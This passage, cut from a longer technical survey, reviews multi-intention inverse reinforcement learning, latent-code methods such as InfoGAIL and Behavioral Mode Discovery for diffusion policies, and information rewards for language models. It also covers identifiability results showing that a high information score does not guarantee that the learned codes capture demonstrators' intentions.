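| Expert | | −5.37 | 331.17 |

PEMIRL's own policy failed as badly as the others, but a new policy trained on its reward succeeded. The original policy and the reward came from the same training run, so the code alone does not explain the success. PEMIRL's reward closed 85% of the gap between the Meta-InfoGAIL reward's result and the expert's in the maze, and 52% with the ant.

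Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator makes a poor reward function because, as in GAIL, its output approaches the same value everywhere once the policy imitates well. It also does not receive the latent code, so it could not distinguish between targets even if its output remained informative. AIRL had no code either and learned an average reward for all the tasks.

Retraining in the new environment took 5.4 million simulation steps in the maze and 18 million with the ant. With the true reward, it took 4 million and 15 million.

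In an appendix, Yu and colleagues test the information term separately, again in the maze with the moved barrier. Without the term, the score fell from −14.13 to −39.24, below every method in the main comparison. This is direct evidence that the term helped the reward to represent the goal. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because the full method scored clearly worse here than in the main test (−9.04), and Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also found that a code with one dimension scored −10.58, better than codes with three (−14.13) or five (−15.41), although they give the true number for the underlying set of tasks as three.

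The demonstrators in these experiments differed in their goals by design, so the results do not show how PEMIRL would handle people who share a goal but prefer different routes to it.

### Large populations

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends PEMIRL to large populations whose members affect one another. A mean field game simplifies such a population by having each member respond to the distribution of everyone's states instead of to each individual. The extension keeps PEMIRL's two conditions and its information term, but the reward also depends on that distribution, which differs from code to code. The program estimates each code's distribution by counting how often the demonstrations visit each state, weighting each demonstration by the probability that q gives to that code.

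In three simulated games, the learned policies stayed close to the experts'. Neither comparison method used a latent code, so these results do not isolate the effect of the information term. Chen, Lin and colleagues also applied the method to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, with a two-valued code. Their model predicted 2.3% to 3.4% more profit per driver and 0.4% to 0.7% fewer passengers served. They suggest that the code captures drivers' preferences, such as for trip length, but do not compare it with a separate record of those preferences.

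### Intentions that switch in animals and people

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) returns to clustering but lets the intention change within a recording. It uses inverse Q-learning, where Q is the value of an action, not the code predictor. If a mouse turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, a Boltzmann-rational model implies that the values of the two actions differ by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Subtracting the expected future value from each action's value gives equations for the immediate reward, which the program can solve directly. An EM procedure divides the recordings among the intentions, assuming that the next intention depends only on the current one.

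Zhu and colleagues applied this to mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions. Two intentions scored best on a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. For mice kept short of water, one reward led to the water port and the other back to the entrance, and the researchers named them "thirsty" and "tired". For mice with free access to water, the rewards corresponded to exploring and returning. The water-seeking reward appeared only in the mice that had reason to be thirsty, which supports the interpretation.

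The number of intentions is less certain, since Sheng and colleagues used three for the water-restricted mice.

In a second experiment, mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed from time to time. Zhu and colleagues found three intentions:

| Name | Behaviour | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stay after success, switch after failure | 86% |
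| Disengaged | Usually stay after success, choose at random after failure | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switch, whatever the result | 56% |

All three could serve the single goal of getting water, in which case they are strategies rather than intentions in the strict sense. The model can represent them as rewards because its state includes the last three choices and their results, so it can reward the act of switching.

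*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied the method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, players choose how much money to put into a common pot, which grows before everyone shares it equally. The researchers first grouped players by how their contributions changed over time, then modelled each group as switching between cooperative and selfish intentions. They classed 21.4% of players as "Switchers", who reversed their intention often. Earlier studies had left 16% to 32% of their data in categories such as "confused" or "other". The new model describes many such players more precisely, but it infers their intentions from their contributions.

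### Comparing learned rewards with the true ones

In simulations, researchers know the true reward and can compare it with the learned one directly. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the EPIC distance, which removes differences due to potential shaping and scale. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. Their method first groups demonstrations by similarity of movement, then learns a separate reward for each group. They compared it with an InfoGAIL variant that uses a few labels, here represented by its best result on each task:

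| Simulated task | Grouping first | InfoGAIL variant |
|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Grouping the demonstrations first gave more accurate rewards on all four tasks, although none of their distances from the true rewards was close to 0. The InfoGAIL variant's rewards were only slightly closer to the true rewards than unrelated rewards were.

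On a fifth task, an arm reached for six targets, but the method found twelve groups because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. The twelve separate rewards had an average distance of 0.71, worse than the 0.62 of the InfoGAIL variant with six codes. Each reward favoured one elbow position, while the true reward depended only on how far the fingertip was from the target. When Mone and colleagues combined the rewards by taking the highest value at each point, the distance fell to 0.54.

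## Finding codes in a policy that has already been trained

InfoGAIL and the methods that followed it train a policy and its codes together. Many robot policies now start as diffusion policies, which learn by behavioural cloning and can reproduce both left and right passes without a latent code. But a diffusion policy has no input for choosing which side to pass on, and it tends to lose one of the two behaviours when reinforcement learning later improves its success rate. The task is then to find codes for the behaviours the policy already produces, and to use those codes to preserve the behaviours during reinforcement learning.

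### What diffusion policies capture

A diffusion policy learns to predict the random noise added to demonstrated actions. To act, it starts from pure noise, w, and removes a little at a time until an action remains. Flow policies train differently but also turn noise into actions. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) explains that the state and w completely determine the action in a flow policy, and in a diffusion policy with a common sampling method. At the fork, some values of w therefore lead left and others lead right.

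This noise is a poor substitute for a latent code. The policy draws new noise for every action or short sequence of actions, whereas passing on the left takes many steps. The same noise can also have different effects in different states.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such policies keep alternatives separate. It used four navigation tasks with known routes, where the policy receives one image and outputs a whole path of 60 steps. A network that gives only one answer per image averaged the routes and never succeeded. Policies that generate varied answers covered nearly all the routes, but on the two tasks with 16 routes, only 37% to 52% of their paths succeeded.

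Many of the failures lie between routes. As with a continuous code, some noise between the values for two routes produces a path that follows neither. Datres and colleagues call these regions "bridges". The results for a flow policy were:

| Task | Routes | Sensitivity to noise | Invalid share between routes | Successful paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | Negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | Negligible | 99% |
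| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 55% | 41% |

Sensitivity is L/Δ, where L is the steepest measured change in the path as the noise changes and Δ is the distance between routes. A sensitive policy switches routes abruptly and leaves only narrow bridges. Datres and colleagues also prove that L/Δ limits the number of routes, N, that a policy can cover. If each route must have a probability above 1%, then N ≤ 1 + 545 L/Δ. Even the Corridor policy's sensitivity would allow about 900 routes, so this limit does not explain its failures. The wide bridges are a more likely cause.

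Success on standard benchmarks is weak evidence of this ability. On five common simulated benchmarks, Datres and colleagues estimated an average of only 1.0 to 1.23 modes per state. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared policies on 28 benchmarks and attributed the advantage of diffusion and flow policies mainly to adding noise in training and computing each action in several supervised steps.

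### Adding a code to the noise

Reinforcement learning removes modes because a task reward does not include a bonus for keeping alternatives. Suppose passes on the left succeed 90% of the time and passes on the right 80%. A policy that goes left with probability p succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1p, which is highest when the policy always goes left.

DSRL, a method from Wagenmaker and colleagues, improves a diffusion policy without changing its weights. It trains a small steering policy to choose the diffusion policy's input noise, and treats the diffusion policy as part of the environment. In some tests on real robots, this raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes. But the training does not reward the steering policy for keeping more than one way of succeeding.

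Longhini and colleagues give the steering policy a latent code. Their method, Behavioral Mode Discovery (BMD), works as follows:

1. Draw a code, c, from a set of equally likely values and keep it for the whole rollout.
2. At each step, the steering policy receives the state and the code, and chooses the noise.
3. The frozen diffusion policy turns the noise into an action.
4. The code predictor, Q, estimates the code from the next state, s′.
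5. The steering policy earns log Q(c|s′) − log p(c), and Q trains on the code that the program drew.

For the first 200 training epochs, this information term is the only reward. Rollouts start short and gradually lengthen, so that the codes separate over a few steps before they have to stay distinct for a whole episode. The second stage adds the task reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,[\log Q(c|s') - \log p(c)].$$

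With two codes in the passing example, always going left has a success rate of 0.9. Going left on one code and right on the other lowers the average success rate to 0.85 but adds at most 1 bit of information. If the information term counts once per rollout, keeping both passes is better for any λ above 0.05.

Q scores states because the noise can affect the world only through the actions. The next state can't contain more information about the noise than the action does, so I(w;s′) ≤ I(w;a). Ignoring actions with no lasting effect matters more here than in InfoGAIL, because BMD has no discriminator to penalise meaningless twitches. Longhini and colleagues also add random noise to Q's input during training to hide small differences between states. Some formulas in their appendix also give Q the action, but the argument for the method requires Q to receive only states.

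### Checking the score against known modes

To test whether the score reflects the number of modes, Longhini and colleagues trained three diffusion policies to move a point across a plane. The demonstrations led to one, two or four goals. They then ran mode discovery on each policy with four code values:

| Goals in the demonstrations | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 nats (0 bits) | 0 nats (0 bits) |
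| 2 | 0.58 nats (0.84 bits) | 0.69 nats (1 bit) |
| 4 | 1.06 nats (1.53 bits) | 1.39 nats (2 bits) |

The maximum applies if the codes reveal only the goal.

The score rose with the number of goals but underestimated it, since 1.53 bits corresponds to only 2.9 equally likely codes. One likely reason is that every rollout starts at the same point, so the early states contain little evidence about the code. Three cleanly separated modes could also produce a score of 1.53 bits, since their maximum is 1.58 bits. The score is therefore better for comparing policies than for counting modes.

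The most reassuring result is for one goal, where the policy showed no measurable difference in behaviour between its four codes. Hausman and colleagues' arm, by contrast, developed a second route for its spare code.

### Keeping modes during fine-tuning

Longhini and colleagues combined the information term with three ways of improving a trained policy: steering its noise, adding a small learned correction to its actions, and changing its weights. Each cell in the table below gives the number of modes in which at least 80% of attempts succeed, averaged over three training runs, first without the information term and then with it. A dash means the paper reports no result.

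| Task | Known modes | Before fine-tuning | Steering | Correction | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals, turned 22.5° | 4 | – | 1.00 → 1.33 | 4.00 → 4.00 | 2.33 → 4.00 |
| Four goals, turned 45° | 4 | – | 0.33 → 0.33 | 2.00 → 4.00 | 1.67 → 3.00 |
| Reach past a bar | 2 | 0 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Lift a peg | 2 | 0 | 0.67 → 1.67 | 1.00 → 2.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
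| Avoid obstacles | 24 | 20 | 2.00 → 10.00 | 1.00 → 7.33 | 6.33 → 9.67 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | 4 | 0 | 1.00 → 3.67 | 3.67 → – | 1.33 → – |
| Kitchen chores | 24 | 0 | 1.00 → 2.33 | 1.00 → – | 0.67 → – |

A zero before fine-tuning means no mode was reliable. On the reaching, lifting and walking tasks, the original policies already attempted all the modes about equally often.

The information term increased the number of reliable modes in most comparisons and never reduced it. On the walking task, Longhini and colleagues also tried rewarding the steering policy for random actions or for reaching unfamiliar states, but both versions kept only one goal. However, a plain correction kept as many goals as steering with the information term, so the term is not always necessary.

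Even with the information term, a policy can lose half or more of its behaviours. In the obstacle task, a robot hand has to cross a table by one of 24 routes. The original policy used 20 of them and succeeded in 94% of attempts. Steering raised the success rate to 100% with or without the information term, but left only 10 reliable routes with it and 2 without. Changing the weights with the information term kept fewer than half of the original routes and left the success rate at 94%, so leaving the policy alone would have been better.

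Longhini and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning favours shorter routes. The number of codes may also matter. They list 4, 8 and 16 codes for their experiments, except for the kitchen task, which had 64. With 16 codes, a policy can get the full information reward by using 16 distinct routes, so this reward gives it no incentive to preserve the other eight routes.

In the kitchen task, a robot has to complete three of four chores: opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on a burner and switching on a light. There are 24 possible orders, but the original policy never got beyond two chores and completed only three different pairs. Fine-tuning without the information term left one successful order. With the term, the robot extended each of the three pairs to a third chore, although some training runs lost one of them. Runs averaged 2.33 successful orders, so the method preserved most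 of what the original policy could do. Overall success was 82%, compared with 99% for ordinary steering.

When codes are equally likely, a robot can also keep attempting something it can no longer do. When the researchers immobilised a joint of the walking robot, ordinary steering succeeded 98% of the time by always going to one goal. Steering with the information term still divided its attempts almost evenly among four goals and succeeded 69% of the time. One of the goals had a success rate of only 2%.

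Q has to keep learning during fine-tuning because the policy reaches new states. When Longhini and colleagues froze both Q and the steering policy during fine-tuning on the lifting task, success fell to zero. They recommend updating Q slowly so that the codes keep their meanings. After fine-tuning with corrections, the robot still lifted the peg from both sides when its noise was random again. The codes can therefore help preserve modes even if nobody uses them to control the final policy.

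### What a frozen policy can and cannot invent

A steering policy can choose only among actions that the frozen policy can produce. This makes invention harder than in InfoGAIL, where the information term can change the policy itself, but it also prevents some useful changes. When the four goals were rotated by 45°, steering failed with or without the information term, while corrections with that term reached all four. A correction can supply actions that the original policy lacks, but it can also take the robot further from the demonstrations.

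Longhini and colleagues go further and say that the information term cannot alter the distribution of states when the diffusion policy is frozen. That is too strong, because the choice of noise affects where the robot goes. Suppose a diffusion policy moves a car 1 cm to the left or right at random at each step. After 100 steps, the car is typically only about 10 cm from its original line, because most of the shifts cancel out. A steering policy that always picks the noise for "left" could move it by a metre. The diffusion policy would often take each of these actions, but the complete path may be unlike any demonstration. Q could then easily distinguish a "left drift" code from a "right drift" code.

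A diffusion policy that returns to the demonstrated route after small deviations would limit such drift. This may be why the policy with one goal scored zero.

A steering policy might also select noise from a bridge between two modes. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that a diffusion policy's actions match the demonstrators' distribution only if the noise is drawn from its usual distribution. Longhini and colleagues penalise noise that departs from this distribution, which discourages extreme values but may not discourage noise on a bridge, since that noise may be ordinary.

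Codes can also separate behaviour more finely than intended. In one of three training runs on the walking task, two codes led to the same goal, leaving one of the four goals without a code. Longhini and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the states visited on the way. In the other two runs, the codes covered all four goals, but no code value led to the same goal in both runs.

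### The same reward in language models

*UpSkill* applies an information reward to language models, to make repeated attempts at a problem less alike. The code is a number from 1 to 5 in the prompt. The model can calculate the probability of every token, meaning a word or part of a word, under each of the five codes, so the method needs no Q. For a problem x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the reward is

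$$\sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\,|\,x,c,y_{<t})}{\tfrac15\sum_{c'}p(y_t\,|\,x,c',y_{<t})}.$$

Training adds this to a reward for correct answers. The researchers tested three small open models on 500 school arithmetic problems, with five attempts at each problem. After information training, each attempt used a different code. The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer, using the best reported setting for each method:

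| Model | Original | Correctness reward only | Correctness and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 86.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

The information reward helped Qwen clearly and Llama slightly, but it made the smallest model worse than before training. The researchers did not evaluate runs that had visibly collapsed. Runs often collapsed because the model produced a different kind of "gibberish" for each code, which made the code easy to guess but the answers useless.

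Unlike BMD, UpSkill changes the model's weights. Penalising departures from the original model partly acts like freezing it. When trained with only the information reward and this penalty, the smallest model scored 71.2%, compared with 62.0% without the penalty.

In one Qwen model, some codes came to make the model answer in Spanish, in Chinese or in programming syntax. In a Llama model, one code gave long-winded answers, another gave chaotic ones, and two gave similar step-by-step solutions. The formula may encourage such surface differences. If one code means Spanish and another means English, the first word usually reveals the code, and later words add almost no information about it. But the formula compares every token with an equal mixture of all the codes, as if the earlier words had revealed nothing, so it rewards the same difference repeatedly.

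The average reward can therefore exceed the true mutual information, whereas Q's score is a lower bound on it. Near the end of one Qwen run, the reported average reward was 8.05, but a code with five equally likely values can carry at most 1.61 nats (2.32 bits).

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, also look for codes in a trained model, but with a different objective. A second network infers a code from each of the model's own answers, and an adapted copy of the model learns to reproduce the answer from the problem and the code. Standard training left the code unused because the copy can already reproduce the answers without it. To counter this, they give more weight to tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, since strategy choices often occur there.

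They argue that an informative code is not enough, because it could represent wording or formatting. Their test takes a code chosen for one problem, applies it to a related problem and checks whether the model uses the same strategy on both. On artificial tasks such as sorting, addition and finding a path through a grid, their method did better on this test than standard training, and the model still produced valid solutions. Giving more weight to the easily predicted tokens instead made the results worse. Even with their method, the same code could stand for different strategies in different kinds of task.

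## Why a high information score does not show that the right intentions were found

A code can be easy to predict from behaviour and still have nothing to do with intention, like the language-model code that came to mean answering in Spanish. More data, longer training or a better code predictor will not necessarily fix this, because many ways of dividing the demonstrations can score equally well on the objective, and dividing them by intention is at most one of these.

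### Four behaviours and two code values

Suppose drivers approach a fork and leave by exit A or exit B, which is their goal, and drive either fast or slowly. The four combinations are equally common, and every instance of a combination looks the same. The code has two equally likely values, so each value has to cover two combinations. As with four targets and two codes, there are three possible pairings:

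| Division | Code 1 | Code 2 | Information about the whole behaviour | About the goal alone | About the speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By goal | A fast, A slow | B fast, B slow | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| By speed | A fast, B fast | A slow, B slow | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Mixed | A fast, B slow | A slow, B fast | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

All three codes reach the maximum of 1 bit, because a complete trajectory always reveals the code. The exit and speed together identify the mixed code, but either alone gives no information about it.

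All three divisions also allow perfect imitation, because each combination can still make up a quarter of the pooled rollouts, as in the demonstrations. The policy must be able to choose at random between distinct actions, and the state must include enough history. Under the mixed code, for example, the policy picks a speed at random at the start, keeps to it, and at the fork takes the exit determined by its speed and code, which it can do if the state includes the current speed.

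Both parts of the objective therefore have the same value for all three divisions. Changing the information weight, λ, changes all three totals by the same amount, so they remain equal.

### Every even division is a solution

The same argument works for any data. Take any rule f that assigns each demonstration to one code value, and let the share of demonstrations assigned to value k equal its probability in the code prior, p(k). Under code k, the policy reproduces the demonstrations assigned to k, at their relative frequencies. If p_E is the distribution of demonstrations, then

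$$\sum_k p(k)\,p_E(\tau\,|\,f(\tau)=k) = p_E(\tau), \qquad I(c;\tau)=H(c)-H(c\,|\,\tau)=H(c)-0.$$

The first equation means that the pooled rollouts match the demonstrations exactly. The second means that the information term is at its maximum. No policy can do better on either part, so every such rule is a best solution for every positive λ. (This leaves out the optional bonus for random actions.)

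The rule has to depend on what the demonstrators did. A code cannot represent the starting position or another car's sudden braking, because the program draws the code independently of these events. Many rules still meet this condition. There are about 5 × 10²² ways to split the 80 demonstrations in each of InfoGAIL's driving tasks into two groups of 40, and each split would score 1 bit if Q could recognise every demonstration individually.

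The names of the codes are also arbitrary. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in their experiment with circular paths, where they matched the colours of the codes to those of the experts only for display. This ambiguity is harmless, but if the codes represent speed rather than goals, renaming them does not fix the problem.

Unequal frequencies can help identify the right intentions in an idealised case. If 70% of drivers take exit A and 60% drive fast, independently of each other, the four combinations make up 42%, 28%, 18% and 12% of the data. Only dividing the drivers by exit produces groups of 70% and 30%, so a code prior with those values would identify that division. But if speeds vary within the slow group, separating the fastest 70% of drivers from the rest fits the prior equally well.

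The same problem arises when mutual information is used to sort data into clusters. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (Ohl, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) considers data from two bell curves of equal width. A sharp boundary between the curves gives a high score, but so does any equally sharp boundary that splits the data in half. For instance, if the curves are centred at −5 and 5, putting everything between those values in one cluster and everything else in the other would cut both curves in half and still score about 1 bit.

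### What breaks the tie in practice

In practice, training is more likely to reach some of these solutions than others. In InfoGAIL, the strongest influence on which one it reaches may be that Q scores each step separately. Suppose the drivers' speed is visible at all ten steps of a trajectory, but their goal only in the last four. A speed code then scores 1 bit per step on average, and a goal code scores 0.4 bits, as in the earlier example of codes that share six steps. The mixed code also scores 0.4 bits, because it cannot be inferred from speed alone before the fork.

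The speed code therefore scores 0.6λ bits more per step, even if the demonstrators cared only about their exit. If the goal were visible from the start and the speed only near the end, the goal code would score higher. The per-step score is highest for whichever difference is visible for longest. A Q that takes whole trajectories as input would remove this bias, but the three divisions would then have equal scores again.

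The choice of network also affects which code is learned. If fast and slow are written as +1 and −1, and exits A and B likewise, the mixed code is the product of the two numbers. A linear classifier can learn the goal code or the speed code perfectly, but for the mixed code it can get at most three of the four combinations right. Larger networks can learn the mixed code too, but they generally learn gradual, simple rules more easily.

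This makes the mixed code less likely but does not determine whether the code will represent goal or speed. The units of measurement may affect that. If the speeds are 60 and 90 km/h and the exits are 4 metres apart, the raw numbers differ by 30 for speed and 4 for exit position. Measured in hundreds of km/h, the same speeds differ by only 0.3. A network might therefore learn a different code from the same driving after a change of units.

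Ohl and colleagues build such a preference into the objective by replacing the KL divergence inside mutual information with measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which grows as groups move further apart. This would break the drivers' tie, but the result would depend on how the researcher measures distance. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because the field has no agreed definition of a cluster, as Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025) point out in *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information*.

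Chance also matters, because the information term amplifies small accidental differences between codes. Code 1 may begin with slightly more fast drives than code 2 in one run, and with slightly more drives to exit A in another. If nothing else favours either division, the initial difference can decide whether the codes end up separating drives by speed or by exit.

Experiments on images confirm that networks with the same information score can differ in how useful their output is. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) trained several kinds of network to the same value of a bound on mutual information, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what they had learned. The results depended more on the type of network than on the method of estimating the information. The paper also constructed a network that kept all the information in an image, and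 so had the highest possible mutual information, but the classifier did worse with its output than with the raw pixels.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related result for continuous codes in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018; presented at ICML 2019). A representation is "disentangled" if each of its numbers depends on only one of the factors that vary in the data. For driving, one number might represent speed and another the distance to the car in front.

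The theorem applies to a vector z of two or more independent continuous factors. It shows that infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, even though every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

Two factors that each follow a standard bell curve provide the simplest case. Define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new variables, u₁ and u₂, are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Suppose one simulator draws z₁ and z₂ and turns them into a drive, while another draws u₁ and u₂, converts them back into z₁ and z₂, and then produces the drive in the same way. The two simulators produce identical data, so a learner that receives only the data must give the same answer for both. But an answer that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes u₁ with u₂, so the learner is wrong about at least one of the simulators, however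 much data it has. The same construction works for factors with other distributions if each factor is converted to a bell curve before the rotation and converted back afterwards.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and learners without built-in preferences, so Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats the point that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right factors. This requires the model's built-in preferences to fit the data.

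The same paper tested how well this works by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues also looked for a way to pick out the good models without labels, but quantities such as the reconstruction error and the training objective showed no clear relationship with disentanglement. Anyone who trains several imitation policies and keeps the one with the highest information score may therefore not be keeping the one that best captures the intentions.

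*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) cites the theorem as proof that unsupervised methods such as InfoGAIL are unreliable in theory, and uses it to argue for adding labels. But the theorem requires continuous variables, so it does not cover InfoGAIL's usual codes, which are categorical. A single categorical code has no separate components to disentangle, and the argument about even divisions already covers this case.

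The theorem has a close counterpart for several categorical codes. If the fork example has two independent codes with two values each, there are four code combinations for the four behaviours. The combinations can be matched one-to-one with the behaviours in 24 ways, all of which score 2 bits. One code represents the goal and the other the speed in only 8 of these matchings. In the other 16, one of the codes is the mixed code.

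Discrete codes have an advantage, since there are limited alternatives and an extra assumption can sometimes rule them out. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes that models with discrete hidden variables can be recoverable up to a reordering of the variables, even when those variables affect the data in highly non-linear ways. Its framework assumes that each measurement depends on only a few hidden variables. In the fork example, with a goal code and a speed code, the speedometer reading depends only on the speed code and the final position only on the goal code. If the mixed code replaces the goal code, the final position depends on both the mixed code and the speed code. A preference for fewer links would favour the first arrangement, but InfoGAIL's objective doesn't include one.

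### When hidden causes can be recovered

Sequences offer more evidence than single images because the same hidden cause affects many steps. Several recent papers prove that certain hidden causes in sequential data are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would allow only one answer, apart from a change of labels, but each proof relies on assumptions that InfoGAIL does not make.

Some results concern systems that switch between hidden regimes, each with its own rule for the next state. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves identifiability when each regime gives the next state a bell-curve distribution, whatever the probabilities of the regime sequences. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the underlying fact that a mixture of distinct bell curves can be separated into bell curves in only one way. *Identifiable Markov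 Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) relies on a more general condition, linear independence, which means that no component equals a weighted sum of the others.

These assumptions exclude arbitrary divisions, because a group that combines two different behaviours is not a simple component. In the driver example, such a method might recover the four combinations of goal and speed, but it would not show whether to group them by goal or by speed.

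**Crossed goals and styles.** Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, address the grouping directly. They assume that each trajectory combines one of K reward functions with one of H "temperatures", which control how randomly the demonstrator acts. This resembles the fork example, with temperature in place of speed. They prove that the distribution of unlabelled trajectories determines the rewards, the temperatures, the numbers of each and the frequency of every combination, provided that:

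- the environment is known, has finitely many states, and allows travel from any state to any other;
- demonstrators choose actions according to the assumed Boltzmann-rational model;
- the rewards have a standard form and scale, which removes potential shaping;
- all K × H combinations occur;
- the trajectories are long enough.

Trajectories of 2KH|S| − 1 steps are long enough, where |S| is the number of states. For two rewards and two temperatures on the simulated 80-state grid, this is 639 steps, although shorter trajectories may also work. The proof first identifies the policies from the frequency of each action in each state. It then separates each policy into a reward and a temperature, and groups the policies that share one or the other.

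Even when the mixture is identifiable, individual trajectories may be hard to classify. With only ten steps per trajectory, more training data improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the classification of new trajectories. Longer trajectories improved both. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) treats this classification as a separate problem, where the error rate can depend on the length and number of trajectories and on the number of groups.

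Zhu, Fang and Zheng also applied their model to 140 migration records from 79 white storks. The model scored best on their selection criterion with four rewards and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that flew south-west, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. The link with age gives the groups some meaning outside the model, but it doesn't confirm what the birds preferred.

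The proof also depends on what counts as a goal. Temperature describes inconsistency, whereas a driver may go fast because they want to arrive early. That wish belongs in the reward, so the model would assign different rewards to fast and slow drives to A.

**Meanings that stay the same across states.** *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) studies methods that infer hidden actions from pairs of video frames. Such methods can learn a code that means "left" in one state and "right" in another. The mixed code for the drivers has this fault, since code 1 means exit A at high speed and exit B at low speed.

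Lachapelle proves that each action gets its own code value, with the same meaning in every state, under the following conditions. The effect of an action must change continuously with the state, and different actions must always have different effects. The states in which demonstrators take a given action must form one connected region, and the regions for different actions must overlap. The learner must also use continuous functions and avoid ambiguous codes. If drivers took both exits at every speed from slow to fast, the meaning of a code could not reverse without a sudden jump, which continuity rules out. If their speeds fell into two separate clusters, the regions would not be connected and the meaning could reverse between clusters.

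In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026), the learner sees who produced each recording but not the actions. Schur compares this to watching a television change channels. If the channel changes equally often for everyone, the television may be faulty, but if the frequency depends on who is watching, someone is probably using the remote control.

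The hidden actions are identifiable if there are at least as many demonstrators as actions, the demonstrators' habits differ enough, and identity affects the next observation only through the action. With one demonstrator, they are generally not identifiable. InfoGAIL does not use demonstrators' identities, so recording them could add useful evidence. But identity alone would not determine what a code means, because two drivers with the same goal can drive at different speeds.

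The closest result to InfoGAIL's information term comes from skill discovery, which has no demonstrations. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method in which each skill is a direction, and the reward is high when the learned features of the state change in that direction. The paper proves that the learned features equal the true features of the environment, such as position and orientation, up to a linear transformation.

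This requires the skills to cover every direction, each change of state to reveal its skill, and the changes to follow a particular distribution around the skill's direction. The predictor must also have a specific form and reach its optimum. Reizinger and colleagues state that estimating mutual information is generally not enough without such assumptions. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, using a small fixed set of skills recovered the state less accurately than using a continuous supply of new ones, and InfoGAIL often uses only two or three codes. More importantly, the theorem concerns what the predictor learns about the environment, not the intentions behind the behaviour. For example, recovering a car's position does not reveal why the driver went there.

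### Why the codes may often be meaningful anyway

Li and colleagues write that InfoGAIL captures the structure of the demonstrations better than other methods, "often recovering semantically meaningful factors", but they do not claim that it always finds the right ones. They also chose demonstrations with two significant modes. When one difference is much larger than all the others, most other ways of dividing the demonstrations depend on small variations in steering or speed that would be harder for a network to learn.

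The policy's single bell curve of actions also helped the code capture the passing side. If the code had captured speed instead, the policy would have had to pass on both sides under each code value, which a single bell curve represents badly. The imitation objective alone therefore favoured a separate code value for each side. A more flexible policy, such as a diffusion policy, could produce both passes under one value, so imitation would no longer favour separating them.

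These arguments make it plausible that a code will capture the dominant difference in the data, but that difference may not be the demonstrators' intention. The information score does not show whether a particular run has found it. Li and colleagues could interpret their codes because they knew which manoeuvres the demonstrations contained and could inspect the rollouts.

Repeating the training with different random seeds is a partial check. If the codes separate goals in one run and speeds in another, at least one run has missed the intention. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a per-step Q that favours speed could produce a speed code every time, even if every driver cared only about the exit.

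## Testing the codes against known labels

Labels allow a stronger check than agreement between training runs. If a researcher knows which manoeuvre or type of driver each demonstration shows, and trains without this knowledge, comparing the codes with the labels shows what they captured. The test has six steps:

1. Set aside some labelled demonstrations that no network trains on.
2. Run the code predictor, Q, on each of them and record the likeliest code. If Q scores single steps, take the code it picks most often.
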